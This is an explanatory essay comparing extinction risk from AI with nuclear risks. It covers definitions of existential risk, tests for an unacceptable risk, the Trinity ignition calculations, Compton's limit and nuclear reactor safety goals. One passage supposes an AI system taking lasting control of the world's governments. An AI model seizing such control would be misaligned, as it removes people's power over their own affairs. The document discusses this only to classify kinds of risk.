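# Extinction risk from AI compared with nuclear and biological risks, and how a risk is judged unacceptable

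## Extinction, catastrophe and the kinds of test for an unacceptable risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology.

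The signatories' sentence groups three dangers together but gives no probability for any of them and no level at which a danger becomes too great to accept. It mentions extinction only in connection with AI. The press release's headline goes further, describing the risk as "on scale with nuclear war", a comparison of size that the sentence does not make. Checking that comparison, or judging any of the three risks unacceptable, requires knowing which disaster is meant, over what period, and by what rule a society decides that a risk is too high.

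### Three sizes of disaster

Extinction risk is the probability that a given cause kills every human within a stated period. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting loss of control over its own affairs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example in which humanity survives. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity (studies often use 10 per cent), but recovery is possible.

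The choice among these definitions can reverse the order in which technologies rank. If a nuclear war killed 90 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, it would be the worst event in history but not an extinction, because 800 million people would survive. Physicists have considered accidents at particle colliders that would destroy the whole Earth. These accidents have no smaller version, so their entire probability, however tiny, counts as extinction risk. An engineered virus that killed a tenth of humanity and then died out would count only as a global catastrophe. An AI system that took lasting control of the world's governments but left everybody alive would be an existential catastrophe without being an extinction or a global catastrophe, so AI ranks higher when the measure is existential risk.

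Published estimates often blur these differences. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) collects 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some concern human extinction, others a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some do not specify a severity. The probabilities also differ in meaning. Some are based on how often an event has happened, but most in this field express how strongly somebody believes that an unprecedented event will happen. Other people can challenge the reasons for that belief but cannot check it against a record.

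### Individual risk, societal risk and expected loss

Even with the disaster defined, there are several ways to measure the danger. For example, two chemical plants might each have 1,000 neighbours. Small leaks at the first plant kill one neighbour a year on average. The second plant never leaks, but every year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that kills all its neighbours.

Individual risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular exposed person, is 1 in 1,000 at both plants. Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is one death a year at both. The plants differ only in societal risk, the yearly chance that one event kills many people at once, which is zero at the first and 1 in 1,000 at the second. Engineers plot societal risk on an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people, or how often a regulator will allow such accidents.

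*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes a common proposal for giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It sets the social cost of an accident at N, the number of deaths, raised to some power greater than 1. With a power of 1.2, an explosion that kills 1,000 people weighs as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. This extra weight can draw money toward preventing rare large accidents and away from preventing frequent small ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also doubted that any formula based on the death toll alone could work. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but shook the American nuclear industry, and they suggest that people took it as information about future accidents.

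Individual risk is a particularly poor guide to extinction risk. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 gives each person a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which sounds like the risk of a dangerous job, but the expected loss is 800,000 deaths a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. A regulator who applied that limit to extinction and looked only at individual risk would find a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 just within the limit.

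### Yearly risks and one-off risks

Small yearly risks accumulate. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving each year is 0.9999. The chance of surviving a century is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 0.990, so the risk of extinction over the century is about 1 per cent. Multiplying the yearly risk by 100 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut works only for small risks. For a risk of 1 in 100 a year, it gives 100 per cent, while the correct figure is about 63 per cent. These estimates of 1 and 63 per cent assume that the risk is the same every year and doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years.

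A one-off risk, such as an experiment run once with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, does not accumulate in this way. A standing risk of 1 in 10,000 a year matches it after one year and is about a hundred times as large after a century. To compare the two, we have to choose a period for the standing risk, and an arsenal of weapons has no natural end date. We also have to judge whether the experiment will happen only once. Companies release one AI system after another, so a risk per release behaves more like a yearly risk than a one-off risk.

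Other units cause the same problem. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, this is 3 in a million a year, and the chance of at least one such failure across a large fleet is many times higher.

### Six kinds of test

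An acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding whether to take a risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice reflects an ethical view about utility, fairness or rights, which the people choosing rarely state. Six kinds of rule recur in the history of dangerous technologies, often in combination.

A **fixed numerical limit**, or risk threshold, states the maximum likelihood allowed for a given amount of harm, as the aviation rule does. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for a company or regulator to rationalize a risk later, when money and prestige depend on going ahead. But a limit is only as good as the estimate compared with it, and a strict limit gives people a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a case alone. The number itself may also be poorly justified. According to an article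 on Econlib, the familiar standard of one in a million came from the US Food and Drug Administration, where officials wanted a figure essentially equivalent to zero. Each of us has roughly that chance of dying in any given hour, according to the article.

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** A limit alone gives nobody a reason to reduce a risk below it, so British safety law adds a duty to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, divides risks into three regions. In the top region, the risk is intolerable and the operator must reduce it almost irrespective of cost. In the middle region, the operator must show, case by case, that it has done what is reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, following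 up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough. The scheme began with nuclear power, and when HSE consulted on extending it to other industries, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, respondents accepted it as universally applicable. It is hard to apply to extinction, because comparing costs with gains requires a value for what would be lost, and no regulator has a settled value for the loss of everybody. The duty is also weak where no good remedy exists, since a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce is already as low as reasonably practicable, and only the limit above the middle region rules it out.

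**Weighing costs against benefits.** Refusing a technology can also lead to deaths, if it would have produced medicines or cheap energy, and a rule based only on the danger leaves those deaths out. Cost-benefit analysis expresses the harms and benefits in the same unit. American agencies count about 10 million dollars for each expected death, a figure called the value of a statistical life. At that rate, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 costs 8 trillion dollars a year, counting only people now alive. The usual objection is that a total doesn't show who gains and who bears the risk. For extinction, the answer also depends almost entirely on how much one values future generations. If that value is vast enough, the calculation can lead to fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous good always outweighs a certain but modest one.

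Under a test of precaution or prohibition, a society may forbid an activity before anyone can estimate the probability of harm, because the harm would be so grave and irreversible. The case for this is especially clear with extinction, because societies usually learn what is safe enough by having accidents and correcting their mistakes, and nobody would be left to do that after an extinction. It is hard to decide when to apply the rule. People can imagine a catastrophe arising from almost any new technology, so a rule that doesn't specify how plausible the catastrophe must be would forbid nearly all of them, including those that protect against other dangers.

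One test compares a new risk with risks people already bear. If people live with one danger without complaint, it seems inconsistent to forbid a smaller one. The test is easy to explain and doesn't require putting a price on life. But it assumes that people have accepted the old danger, when they may have had no way to escape it. It also sets no limit on total risk, which can keep rising if every new technology is allowed to add as much risk as an old one.

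One test of whether a risk is acceptable is whether the people exposed to it consent. A climber who knows the odds and goes up anyway wrongs nobody. Consent respects people's right to decide what happens to their own lives, and it may be enough when a risk is confined to willing adults. It is unobtainable for a risk to everyone, because eight billion people cannot all agree and future generations cannot be asked. Requiring unanimity would also give each person a veto over everybody else. Public consultation is the practical substitute, and opinion polls are a much weaker one. The Center for AI Safety cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said they believed AI threatens humanity's future, but the poll covers one country and measures belief about the danger, not how much risk those people would accept in return for the benefits.

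### What past behaviour reveals

The last two tests raise the factual questions of which risks people have accepted and whether it matters if they chose them. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer these questions with accident statistics. He assumed that society had arrived, by trial, error and correction, at an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths. If so, the records should show what level of risk people accept for a given benefit, and a government could apply the same level to new technologies.

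Starr drew three main findings from the records. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that brought the same benefit. The acceptable risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so that an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. And people seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary death rate from disease.

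Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and could not reproduce his results. Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. Most of a wage, however, pays for the work rather than the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted about two dollars an hour for basic services, risk rose roughly linearly with the remaining pay. The curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary, and without it the risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. For voluntary risks, the best fit was a power of 1.8.

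With those two exponents, the factor of 1,000 cannot hold as a general rule. If involuntary risk rises that much faster with benefit than voluntary risk does, the gap shrinks about eighteenfold every time the benefit doubles, and eventually the curves cross. Otway and Cohen had little trust in their own curves either, since moving a single point could change them greatly. Starr had valued electricity at about 1,000 dollars per person a year, but another reasonable method gave 100. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control were important in whether people accept a risk, and they noted that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, which later writers often dropped.

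A deeper objection is that even perfect accident statistics record the risks people ran, while people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information and few alternatives. Doubts like this led Baruch Fischhoff and co-authors, in 1978, to use a questionnaire to ask people directly what level of risk they found acceptable. Slovic and colleagues, reviewing that study and its successors, report that respondents considered the current risks of most activities unacceptably high. If that is right, Starr was wrong to start from the assumption that people have accepted existing levels of risk. The surveys did support his claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. But they found that voluntariness was one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness, how well people understand the danger, and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

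Surveys have their own weakness, because respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up. But they help explain why experts and the public often disagree. Experts' judgements of risk follow expected deaths per year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk also reflect the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Extinction is the extreme case of both, and almost no one exposed to the risk would have chosen to be.

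## The Trinity test and the limit of three in a million

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. Three years earlier, some of its physicists had asked whether such a bomb might set the air on fire. This seems to have been the first time scientists seriously examined whether an experiment could end life on Earth. One of them later reportedly gave the highest chance of such a catastrophe he had been willing to accept, an early example of a fixed numerical limit on extinction risk.

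The worry began in 1942 at Berkeley, where J. Robert Oppenheimer and a small group were studying how a bomb might work. Edward Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion (the splitting of uranium or plutonium) would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked whether the same heat could also fuse the nitrogen in the air. Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked out the answer. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

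### Why the air does not burn

A fire spreads when each burning patch heats the next one enough to light it. Nitrogen would have to do the same with nuclear reactions. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe the steps in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide extremely hard, which requires an enormous temperature. If they fuse, they can form magnesium and a helium nucleus and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times the energy of a typical chemical reaction. The products then strike and heat other nuclei, which could keep the reaction going.

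But the hot nuclei also heat the electrons around them. An electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays, and because air is transparent to those X-rays, their energy leaves the hot region. The reaction can spread only if radiation carries energy away more slowly than fusion produces it, so that the ratio of loss to production is below 1. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, who wrote up the calculation in a secret report in August 1946, called this ratio the "safety factor".

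They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nearly every sufficiently hard collision caused fusion and that all the energy released stayed where it was produced. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at many tens of billions of degrees, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan reproduces. Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the air around a bomb of the time reached only about a million degrees.

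A ratio of 1.6 is uncomfortably low for a calculation with so little experimental support, since a fusion rate 60 per cent higher than assumed would eliminate the margin. However, the assumed rate was already a high estimate, and no bomb then planned could reach the temperature at which the margin was so small. A larger hot region would also lose energy in another way, because X-rays escaping through it would take more energy from its electrons.

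Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was less likely still. They left open the "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analysed. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically with radioactivity. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work highly desirable.

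Bethe was more confident, partly because of a separate argument based on stars. The elements common in air and water are also common in stars, whose centres are about 20 times as hot as the air around a bomb. Even there, the reactions he considered most important take millions of years to use up their fuel. A star can keep such slow reactions going because its heat takes so long to escape, whereas the small volume heated by a bomb cools almost at once. Bethe acknowledged that estimates of the temperatures inside stars were themselves theoretical, and treated this argument as supplementary evidence. He judged existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", but thought a detailed new assessment was essential before anyone tested an improved bomb.

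Later work supported him. Wiescher and Langanke report that physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei in the 1950s and found it less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, described a simulation at Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory he directed. It began with an explosion of 375 megatons, nearly 19,000 times the size of Trinity, and assumed that nitrogen fused even more readily than the 1946 report had supposed. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the explosion's energy, and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

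The people who went ahead with the test in July 1945 had wartime calculations by Bethe and Konopinski, but not these measurements or the 1946 report. Bethe later insisted that the calculations had settled the matter before the test. Teller was less sure. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

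### Did Compton set a limit?

The figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of the bomb vaporizing the Earth above roughly three in a million. The result came out slightly lower, she wrote, and the project continued. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which would be a limit nine times as strict.)

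No known calculation produced the figure of three in a million. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability of catastrophe and no result from which to derive one. Their safety factor is a ratio of two energy flows, so a value of 1.6 doesn't give the probability that the air would catch fire.

Bethe rejected the story more than once, but on different grounds. After the physicist H. C. Dudley revived it in the *Bulletin* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton (quoted in Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). He wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent contacted him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe instead blamed Compton. He suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his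 head", and called it "far, far too large". Bethe's own language had hardened since he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, as Time reported, that ignition was only "extremely unlikely".

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck. If she had misunderstood him, he had good reason to say so, since her article made him look like a man who had gambled with the future of humanity. He also had time to correct her. He lived for three more years and, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, was still lecturing in the month before he died.

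Buck's account is open to doubt because she had no scientific training and wrote for a publication with a poor reputation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Compton's silence is only moderate evidence, because people often let newspaper errors pass. Still, this would have been a serious error to ignore, and Kent's reading seems more likely. Even if Compton did name the figure, he may have thought of it only in conversation, 14 years after the test.

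People in this dispute also confuse two numbers that happen to be almost the same, an estimate of the risk and the largest risk Compton would have accepted. Bethe was right about the estimate, because nobody had derived three in a million and the physics pointed to something far smaller. But physics can't show whether Compton's limit was right or wrong. Bethe proposed no limit because he thought there was no risk to apply it to. He also said, however, that Compton never saw Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations, and that the question still troubled Compton years later. If so, Compton may have believed that the project was running a real risk close to the most he would accept.

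### Seven thousand expected deaths

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them gives an expected loss of about 7,000 deaths (0.000003 × 2.3 billion). According to AI Impacts, the risk to each person was about as large as that of a single parachute jump. The expected loss can look small compared with the deaths in a world war. The two bombs dropped on Japan that August killed at least 150,000 people.

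That comparison treats a small chance of losing everybody as no worse than the certain loss of 7,000 people, and many people would disagree. Slovic and colleagues describe a formula that gives large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power. With a power of 1.2, the same risk counts as much as about half a million separate deaths.

The figure of 7,000 also omits everyone who would have been born after 1945, including nearly everyone alive today. AI Impacts cites an analysis whose lowest estimate is 10 trillion future people, which raises the expected loss to 30 million. The figure also ignores model error, the chance that the calculation of the risk is itself wrong. If that chance was greater than three in a million, as it easily could have been for an argument without measurements, a calculated risk just below Compton's limit could not show that the true risk was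 also below it.

### Who decided, and what the war justified

Probably only a few scientists and officials assessed the risk and decided what to do about it, and secrecy kept the question from the public for years. A document sent to Washington mentioned the danger, and one of the scientists later complained that officials kept noticing it and asking about it again. But the 2.3 billion people exposed included citizens of neutral countries and of the countries at war with the United States, who had no say.

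In Germany, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect of turning the Earth into a glowing star. According to Nautilus, the German project was held back by its scientists' doubts that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, rather than by this fear.

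Compton and Oppenheimer knew none of this in 1942. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and decided to continue while their colleagues calculated the risk. Yet Buck also quotes Compton as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to a gamble with the survival of mankind. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, which conflicts with a limit of three in a million. Perhaps Compton meant the number as "practically never", much as officials at the Food and Drug Administration wanted one in a million to stand for zero. Otherwise, he thought the danger of a German victory justified a small chance of extinction.

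If the limit was a trade, the reasons for it had changed by the time of the test. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity, so fear of a German bomb could no longer justify the remaining risk. The war with Japan continued, but a Japanese victory was no longer a serious prospect. When a limit depends on an emergency, somebody needs to reconsider it if the emergency changes, and Buck's account mentions no such review.

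Kent objects more generally to letting scientists set these limits case by case. Knowing the physics doesn't make somebody an expert on risk policy, and the people in charge of a project choose which scientists to consult. He wants limits agreed in advance, after a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment. If Compton set his limit at the time, he at least set it before the result was known, so the result could in principle have stopped the project. The "Compton constant", a figure that some researchers want AI companies to calculate, is named after him.

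### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) explains that the bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But lithium-7 turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, much faster than they expected. The extra 9 megatons equalled roughly 600 Hiroshima bombs. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused deaths, though the number is disputed.

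Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. It would have been hard to tell beforehand which calculation to trust based on the physicists' standing, because both came from outstanding physicists in the same weapons programme. In both cases they were predicting what an untried explosion would do, relying partly on a reaction they had not measured well enough.

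The calculations used different methods. To predict Bravo's yield, the designers needed their best estimate of what each material would do. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that the air would not ignite, so they could overestimate the danger at every step and check whether the conclusion still held. They could also partly check their work against the stars. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the work from first principles, and according to Wellerstein they reached essentially the same conclusion.

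These are good reasons to trust the nitrogen result more, but exaggerating the reactions included in a calculation doesn't protect against one that was left out. Wiescher and Langanke note that the 1946 report's calculations omitted the reaction between neutrons from the bomb and nitrogen in the air, which produces radioactive carbon-14. This reaction didn't threaten to ignite the atmosphere, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

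## Nuclear power stations and numerical limits for rare accidents

If Arthur Compton did set a limit for the Trinity test, he set it privately, and nobody had a method for showing that the bomb met it. Engineers who wanted to build nuclear power stations near towns needed a limit they could defend in public and a way to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. British and American engineers and regulators developed both between the 1960s and the 1990s. They designed their rules for accidents that might kill hundreds or thousands of people, but we can extend them, with some difficulty, to an accident that kills everybody.

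### Farmer's line

According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025, American regulators in the 1950s made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical reactor accidents and required several layers of protection against them. They did not estimate how likely an accident was or put a number on the risk that remained.

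In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numerical test for reactor accidents. He plotted the frequency of accidents against their size, measured by how much radioactive iodine-131 escaped, and drew a sloping line to divide acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1980), which reviewed this and rival proposals, reports that the line had a slope of -1.5 on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by 10. An accident that released 10 times as much iodine therefore had to be about 32 times rarer (10 to the power of 1.5), so it added only about a third as much to the expected loss. Farmer also proposed a ceiling of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Later British papers changed the slope to -1, at which large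 and small accidents add equally to the expected loss.

Whether an accident falls below a line for single accidents can depend on how finely an engineer divides it. If the engineer splits one sequence of failures into a hundred more detailed sequences, each a hundredth as frequent, all hundred might fall below the line even though the undivided accident would be above it. The total therefore needs a limit too. The engineer also cannot plot accidents that nobody has thought of. Beninson and Lindell's *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities* describes curves like Farmer's as a way to reject "certain foreseen risks".

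### Estimating accidents that have never happened

To use Farmer's line, engineers needed estimates of how often accidents would happen. The US *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975 provided the first method for making these estimates for light-water reactors, the most common type. It used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a pump failure, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts, lost power and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers take failure rates from the records of similar equipment, multiply them along each branch, and add up the branches that end in a release of radioactivity.

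HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) works through a simplified example in which the main pumps feeding water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failing together is 1 in 10 million a year (1/100 × 1/100,000), which the assessor accepts. The assessor then considers a case in which the reactor shuts down but the emergency pumps fail to remove the remaining heat. If the chance of this is above 1 in 10 million a year, the assessor asks for a second set of emergency pumps. Because a power cut could stop both sets, the assessor may also ask for one of them to run on steam.

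Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, independent failures will stop both once in 10,000 attempts. But if a power cut also stops both once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail about 11 times as often. People can also defeat several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and deliberately suspended the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators removed one safety device after another to run a test.

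Regulators tried to allow for such errors. A Canadian proposal of 1978, described by Griesmeyer and Okrent, barred applicants from claiming that a special safety system would be unavailable less than 1 time in 1,000, however good their evidence. HSE thought nobody could justify claiming that a safety system run by software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. It set a target of no more than one large release in 10 million reactor-years, but would say only that the actual chance was "significantly lower" than 1 in 100,000 a year. It also warned readers not to take a calculated risk of 1 in a million literally. The figure meant roughly that the chance was a hundred times smaller than that of familiar risks, such as death in a motor accident.

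### The British and American limits

HSE wrote its document because Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, thought people had too little information to judge nuclear safety. HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk to gain a benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further if possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

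HSE based its numerical limits on the risks of existing jobs. Few British workers faced a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000, apart from fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots, so HSE made that the most a worker should ordinarily have to tolerate. It set the limit for a member of the public 10 times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It treated a risk below 1 in a million, about the risk of being electrocuted at home, as broadly acceptable. For new nuclear stations, it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, which an inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C station had recommended.

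These numbers are easy to understand but weakly justified. HSE gave no calculation for the factor of 10 between workers and the public, writing only that it "seems clear". The other comparisons assume that people have accepted the dangers of roads and household wiring, the same assumption that weakened Chauncey Starr's argument from accident statistics.

In the United States, the accident at Three Mile Island led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its own safety goals. It proposed them in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. The two numerical objectives are percentages of existing risks. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should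 not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. Many people in the industry thought 1 per cent more appropriate. HSE put the average British risk of developing a fatal cancer at about 1 in 300 a year, and 0.1 per cent of that is about 1 in 300,000 a year.

Estimates of how many people an accident would kill are especially uncertain, so the Commission's 1982 proposal also included a guideline for the reactor itself. A large-scale core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* treats nuclear limits as a model for AI and adds an American benchmark of 1 in a million for a large radioactive release. It says operators must demonstrate that they meet both figures. This overstates the goals' legal force, because the policy statement was not a regulation, although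 it influenced later regulations.

The goals also had gaps. The Commission left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk. NRC (1998) points out that the objectives use yearly averages, which can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as some stages of a shutdown. Because both objectives are percentages, they do not become stricter when an accident could reach more people.

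### The accident record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. Counting reactors, that is five core melts, or 1 per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting accidents, it is three, or about 1 per 6,700. At the American guideline of 1 per 10,000, we would expect two accidents over the same period, and chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. The record is therefore only slightly worse than the guideline, and too short to show that the true rate is higher.

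These accidents should not have been a great surprise either. When the Atomic Industrial Forum, an American trade group, proposed the same limit of 1 in 10,000, it explained that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would then happen once every several decades. With about 400 reactors in the world, the limit allows one such accident about every 25 years.

The comparison is much worse for large releases, which occurred at both Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true frequency had been 1 in a million reactor-years, the chance of two or more such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 5,000. The world's reactors as a group clearly did not meet that benchmark. American and British reactors may still have met it, since neither plant was built under American or British rules. HSE also thought it would be extremely difficult to defeat a British reactor's safety systems the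 way the operators at Chernobyl had.

Fukushima is harder to blame on bad design and reckless operation. An earthquake cut the plant's outside electricity supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Engineers understood this kind of failure well, and HSE used the loss of electricity to several pumps as its example. The hard part was judging which natural events to prepare for. HSE had listed "a massive inrush of seas" and a large meteorite among events so unlikely that not every plant had to prove it could survive them. It relied instead on extra strength in the main components. That may have been sensible for Britain, but it shows how much a calculated risk depends on which events engineers leave out of the calculation.

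We can't tell from operating experience whether a plant meets the strictest limits. To be 95 per cent confident that large releases happen less than once in a million reactor-years, we would need about 3 million reactor-years without a large release. The world's reactors would take some 7,500 years to accumulate that many.

### The American rules under revision

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Commission to revise its regulations and reconsider the basis of its radiation limits. Those limits rely on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the chance of cancer in proportion to its size. If so, even small doses are worth reducing, and the Commission requires operators to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty similar to the British one. According to the order, the model is scientifically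 unsound and forces operators to protect against doses smaller than those people receive from nature.

Another, older argument for relaxing strict rules, made by Griesmeyer and Okrent in 1980, is that expensive safety requirements for one technology can force a society to choose another that does more harm. The Commission's advisory committee estimated at the time that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large power station produces in a year. Its proposed goal for a nuclear plant was fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output. Strict rules may therefore increase deaths if they keep a coal plant running in place of a reactor.

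One argument against the change is that a few extra cancers from small doses would be hard to distinguish from the many that occur anyway, so failing to find them is weak evidence that small doses are safe. In 2021 the Commission itself refused petitions to abandon the model. Replacing the model would also lower the number of deaths that engineers calculate for an accident, so a plant that exceeded a limit could meet it without becoming any safer. The argument for cheaper nuclear power is strongest where a rule costs a great deal and prevents only very small doses. It is a much weaker reason to relax the guideline on core melts, which doesn't depend on how dangerous small doses are.

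### How much rarer should a larger accident be?

An F-N curve avoids the loophole in Farmer's line because it plots the total frequency of all accidents that kill N or more people, and splitting an accident into smaller sequences does not change that total. To draw a limit on the same graph, a regulator chooses a slope and one point, called the anchor.

The British benchmark is that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen at any one site no more than once in 5,000 years. This frequency appears in HSE's work on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. After safety improvements, engineers there calculated that an accident with more than 1,500 casualties had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. HSE compared this with the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. It inferred that society would tolerate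 an annual chance of at most 1 in 1,000 for a major disaster and should aim for 1 in 5,000, or better where it had a choice about running the risk. The benchmark's frequency therefore reflects what engineers had managed to achieve, and it was later applied to a much smaller accident.

The anchor is also less binding than the limits for individuals. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, note that HSE sets clear boundaries for individual risk but gives only guidance on societal risk. HSE estimates that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites are above the anchor.

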